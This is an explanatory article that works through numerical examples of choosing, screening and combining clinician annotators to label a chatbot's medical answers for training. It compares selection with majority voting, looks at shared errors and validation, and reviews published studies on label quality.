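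## A selection procedure worked through with numbers

Suppose a developer has 60 clinicians to judge a chatbot's medical answers. Their true accuracy averages 80% with a standard deviation of 5 points, but the developer doesn't know which clinicians are more accurate. The developer can look for the best clinicians first, or skip selection and ask several clinicians about each answer.

### Settling the question

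A developer could ask the clinicians which of two answers they prefer, or whether an answer could harm a patient. If safety is what matters, the second question is the one to ask, and it gives clinicians the role that Coyne calls evidence. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) collected both kinds of judgment from more than 700 clinicians in over 28 countries, who made 26,804 blind choices between pairs of answers and also scored answers for harmlessness and accuracy. The choices were a poor proxy for safety, so a developer who picked clinicians by their preferences could end up with people who are excellent at judging something other than safety.

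Clearer instructions may improve accuracy more than choosing better annotators. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle images, three annotators judged whether each response was correct. All three agreed on 61% of responses at first, and on 75% after the researchers told them to look for omissions as well as errors and to concentrate on major ones. If annotators err independently on a yes-or-no question, those rates correspond to individual accuracies of about 85% and 91%. That six-point gain is larger than selecting among these 60 clinicians can achieve, though some of it may be illusory, because instructions can also lead people to agree on a wrong answer.

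### Testing all 60 clinicians

The developer draws 150 answers at random from the real work and has every clinician judge all of them, which takes 9,000 labels (one label is one person's judgment of one answer). Since no clinician gets a harder set, these scores need no adjustment for difficulty, though scores from later work may need it.

The developer should also ask a few pharmacists and specialists from outside the pool to write the answer key from current guidelines, rather than use the clinicians' majority answer, because the clinicians may share mistakes.

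With 150 items, the scores have a reliability of 0.70, so shrinkage keeps 70% of each clinician's distance from the average. Someone who gets 135 right (90%) has an estimated accuracy of 87%. The cutoff for the top third is about 124 right, which gives an estimate of 81.9%. A score of 123 gives 81.4%, so clinicians just above and just below the cutoff are practically tied. About 15 of the 20 chosen clinicians will truly belong in the top 20.

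The chosen 20 will average about 86.5% on the test, but their true accuracy will average about 84.6%. A 50-item test would need only 3,000 labels, and the group chosen with it would have a true accuracy averaging 83.6%. Even with a perfect test, that average would be only 85.5%, so there is little point in making the test much longer.

### One selected clinician or several unselected ones

If clinicians err independently, the majority of three picked at random is right 89.6% of the time, five percentage points more than one selected clinician. The label counts below include the 9,000 test labels wherever the developer selects clinicians.

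| Who judges each answer | Accuracy | Labels for 2,000 answers | Labels for 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unselected clinician | 80.0% | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| One selected clinician | 84.6% | 11,000 | 19,000 |
| Three unselected clinicians | 89.6% | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| Three selected clinicians | 93.6% | 15,000 | 39,000 |
| Five unselected clinicians | 94.2% | 10,000 | 50,000 |

The test uses 9,000 labels. Having one selected clinician label each answer instead of three unselected ones saves two labels per answer, so it takes fewer labels overall only beyond 4,500 answers, and the resulting labels are worse. Comparing three selected clinicians with five unselected ones is fairer, since both reach about 94%. The saving is again two labels per answer, so the break-even point is still 4,500 answers. Below that, adding two more people per answer takes fewer labels than testing everyone.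 A developer who keeps the same pool for several projects can spread the labels used for the test across all of them.

The developer could also skip both selection and voting and buy a single label for each of a larger number of answers, as OpenAI usually did in its summarisation project. This works if the model generalises across similar answers, because training then averages their labels. To be equally sure of the majority view, the developer needs about 63% more labels from unselected clinicians than from selected ones. The test then recovers its cost only once the selected clinicians have supplied about 14,200 labels.

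Combining answers also helps with real raters. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) asked ten Mechanical Turk workers to score the emotions in each of 100 headlines. On average, the combined scores of four workers matched the experts' scores as well as one expert's did. Two workers were enough for anger, but ten were too few for fear. On another task, workers voted nine to one against the experts' answer key, which wrongly listed an Egyptian president as the head of a company.

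Developers can combine the two approaches by giving better raters' votes more weight. When Snow and colleagues weighted workers by their record on questions with known answers, accuracy rose by an average of 4.0 points on one task and 3.4 on another.

### When clinicians share mistakes

Voting helps much less if clinicians make the same mistakes. Suppose a fifth of the answers depend on dosing rules that changed recently, and only 24 of the 60 clinicians know each change. Clinicians are right 40% of the time on those answers and 90% on the rest, so they still average 80%.

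| Majority of | If all errors are independent | If a fifth of answers depend on changed rules |
|---|---|---|
| One clinician | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Three clinicians | 89.6% | 84.8% |
| Five clinicians | 94.2% | 85.7% |
| All 60 clinicians | Almost 100% | 80.0% |

Shared errors halve the gain from asking three people. Asking all 60 is no better than asking one, because the majority always votes for the outdated rule.

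Selection can help here if the test favours clinicians who know the changed rules. About 30 of the 150 test answers would depend on those rules. If the chosen clinicians score 84.6% because they know more of the new rules, the majority answer from three of them is right 91.6% of the time. If they score 84.6% only because they make fewer slips, it is right 86.6% of the time. If the people who wrote the answer key also missed the changes, the test would favour clinicians who are out of date.

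Expertise can cause shared errors. In *Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction*, Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty (2017) asked third-year medical students whether sentences stated that one thing caused or treated another. The students tended to say yes when they knew the relation was real, even if the sentence didn't state it. One such sentence stated only that someone had first described the relation between haemophilia and a joint disease. Crowd workers made a different mistake, saying yes to sentences that mentioned a treatment but didn't link it to the second highlighted term. Only one student judged each sentence, so the study can't show how often several students would make the same mistake.

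### When simple screening is enough

A developer may not need a ranking if the main problem is a few careless people. Suppose four people who guess at random join the 60 clinicians, lowering the average accuracy to 78.1%. A 20-question test with a pass mark of 14 would reject about 94% of guessers and about 9% of people whose true accuracy is 80%. Testing all 64 people would take 1,280 labels, and removing those who fail would raise the average by about two points.

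The full test would achieve less than that if the clinicians were more alike. With a true spread of 2 points instead of 5, the 150-item scores would have a reliability of only 0.27, and choosing the top third would raise accuracy from 80% to 81.1%.

*REALM* found this pattern with real raters when it trained small language models on their labels. In one dataset, crowd workers flagged personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions, and their agreement with the answer key ranged from 9% to 100%. With one label per comment, estimating each worker's reliability raised one model's accuracy from 84.7% to 92.4%. In another dataset, 82 trained raters of similar quality labelled emotions in Reddit comments. There, estimating reliability changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +0.4 points compared with the best alternative. The researchers used only the best and worst raters in each dataset, which exaggerates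 the benefit for an ordinary pool and so makes the lack of benefit among the trained raters more convincing.

Screening should come before voting if there are many bad raters. On a third dataset, about toxic comments, *REALM* reports 66.6% accuracy from training on majority labels and 70.8% from keeping every label separate.

Some developers already rely on light screening. Coyne quotes Anthropic's researchers as saying that they banned only a few workers for very poor data. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) gave each demonstrator 15 writing tasks and three screening questions in the same format. The screening questions, all of which a current chatbot would pass, asked for the number of Rs in "strawberry", 50 minutes' pay at $12 an hour, and a recipe using four ingredients.

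The raters in MultiPref seem suited to screening. *RE-PO* estimated that most were highly reliable, and it largely discounted the answers of a smaller group. However, the lowest scores that Huang and colleagues found in MultiPref belonged mainly to people with few ratings on record.

### Checking the choice on new work

Based on the test, the chosen 20 clinicians should average 84.6% and the other 40 about 77.7%, a gap of 6.9 points. To check this, the developer can temporarily keep 20 of the others and assign new answers to both groups at random. If each person judges 50 answers that experts also check, the margin of error on the gap is about 3.4 points. A gap near 7 would support the selection, while a gap near 2 would suggest that the test selected for something other than skill at the real work.

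Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating items, rewording them, and changing their order. Rewording can reveal opinions formed on the spot, and reordering can reveal people who are making minimal effort.

The table sets each step beside the published practice of AI developers.

| Step | Published RLHF practice | What medicine and statistics recommend | How failure would show in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
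| Fix the role | Roles often stay implicit; Anthropic let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" | Decide what makes an answer correct, then ask about that | Each rater is consistent, but the same people keep clashing |
| Test everyone | Entrance tests, often scored by agreement with staff | The same random sample of real work for everyone, with an independent key | Test scores don't predict accuracy on live work |
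| Adjust and shrink | The main published procedures include no adjustment for difficulty | Adjust for difficulty, then shrink short records more | Scores change when the type of work does; newcomers fill the top and bottom places |
| Choose | Fixed pass marks or the researchers' judgment | Compare the gain from selecting with the gain from voting or screening | The chosen group's lead disappears on new work |
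| Keep checking | Second reviewers, agreement rates and some shared items | Hidden checks, recorded skips and random assignment among qualified people | Skips rise, or raters do much better on recognisable checks |
| Test the result | People compare finished models, but rarely models trained on different raters | Train on equal amounts of data from each group and score on independent outcomes | The model matches its raters better but gets no more answers right |

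### Training on each group and comparing the models

More accurate labels don't guarantee a better model. Liu and colleagues say the link between the quality of preference labels and a model's performance is unclear. *DataComp-LM* (2024) found the same problem in choosing training text. It compared automatic filters with people's judgments of the quality of 499 web documents, and the filters that agreed more with people didn't reliably lead to better language models.

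The final test is therefore to train two models that differ only in who labeled their training data. The developer takes, say, 5,000 new answers and gets one label for each from the selected clinicians and another from clinicians drawn at random from all 60. The random group has to include some of the selected clinicians, because drawing it only from the 40 who weren't selected would widen the gap in label accuracy from 4.6 points to 6.9 and make selection look better than it is. The two sets of labels must also be the same size, unlike those in the hospital study of order suggestions, so that quantity can't explain the result.

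Neither group should supply the outcomes used to compare the models. For medical answers, these could be diagnoses confirmed by later tests or an outside panel's verdicts. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) shows what can go wrong otherwise. It trained language models on clinicians' summaries of hospital stays. The models' summaries became more like the clinicians' on all nine combinations of model and measure, but got worse on all nine measurements of groundedness (how well the record supports what a summary says). A developer who measured only similarity to the clinicians would have judged the training a success.

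The comparison also needs enough questions. If exactly one of the two models is right on 100 of 1,000 questions, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy is about two percentage points. Training each model several times from different random starting points would show how much of the difference comes from chance in training.

The closest published medical comparison is by Dumitrache and colleagues, who trained the same type of classifier on different labels for the same 975 sentences. The scores are F1, which combines the share of true relations a classifier finds with the share of its finds that are correct.

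| Source of the labels | "Causes" | "Treats" |
|---|---|---|
| One medical student per sentence | 0.638 | 0.832 |
| One crowd worker per sentence | 0.483 | 0.811 |
| 15 crowd workers per sentence, combined | 0.642 | 0.854 |

With one label per sentence, choosing medical students over crowd workers made a large difference for "causes" and a small one for "treats". Voting among crowd workers closed the gap, and cost 66 cents a sentence against $2 for a student. However, the answers used for scoring weren't fully independent of the labels, because the researchers accepted any answer the students and crowd agreed on and settled most of the other sentences themselves. They also report the crowd's result at the cut-off that worked best for it.

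Snow and colleagues trained a simple word-based program on 100 headlines and tested it on 900 others. On five of seven scores, training on one set of workers' labels produced a better program than training on one expert's labels did on average. This happened even though single workers agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with each other, and even though the test scores came from the other experts, which should have favoured the expert's program. Snow and colleagues suggest that because several people contributed to each set of workers' labels, no one person's bias affected all of it. *Rule Writing or Annotation* supports the idea that a system trained by one person inherits that person's habits. Its programs for finding noun phrases performed almost as well as the individual annotators who had trained them, and no annotator was perfect.

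*SantaCoder* (2023) tested selection by reputation with a language model. One version learned only from software projects that users had starred on the code-sharing site GitHub. The researchers scored it by whether its programs passed tests, which don't depend on anyone's opinion of the code. With 100 attempts at each Java problem, it solved 30%, compared with 35% for the version without the filter. Filtering also leaves less code to learn from, which may explain part of the difference.

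MultiPref would allow a much cleaner test of raters. According to *ResponseRank*, each MultiPref comparison has two labels from people with a graduate degree in the relevant subject and two from ordinary crowd workers. A developer could train one model on one expert label per comparison and another on one crowd worker label per comparison, then score both on questions with verified answers. *ResponseRank* drew one of the four labels at random, while Huang and colleagues combined the two groups. Nobody seems to have published results for models trained on each group separately.
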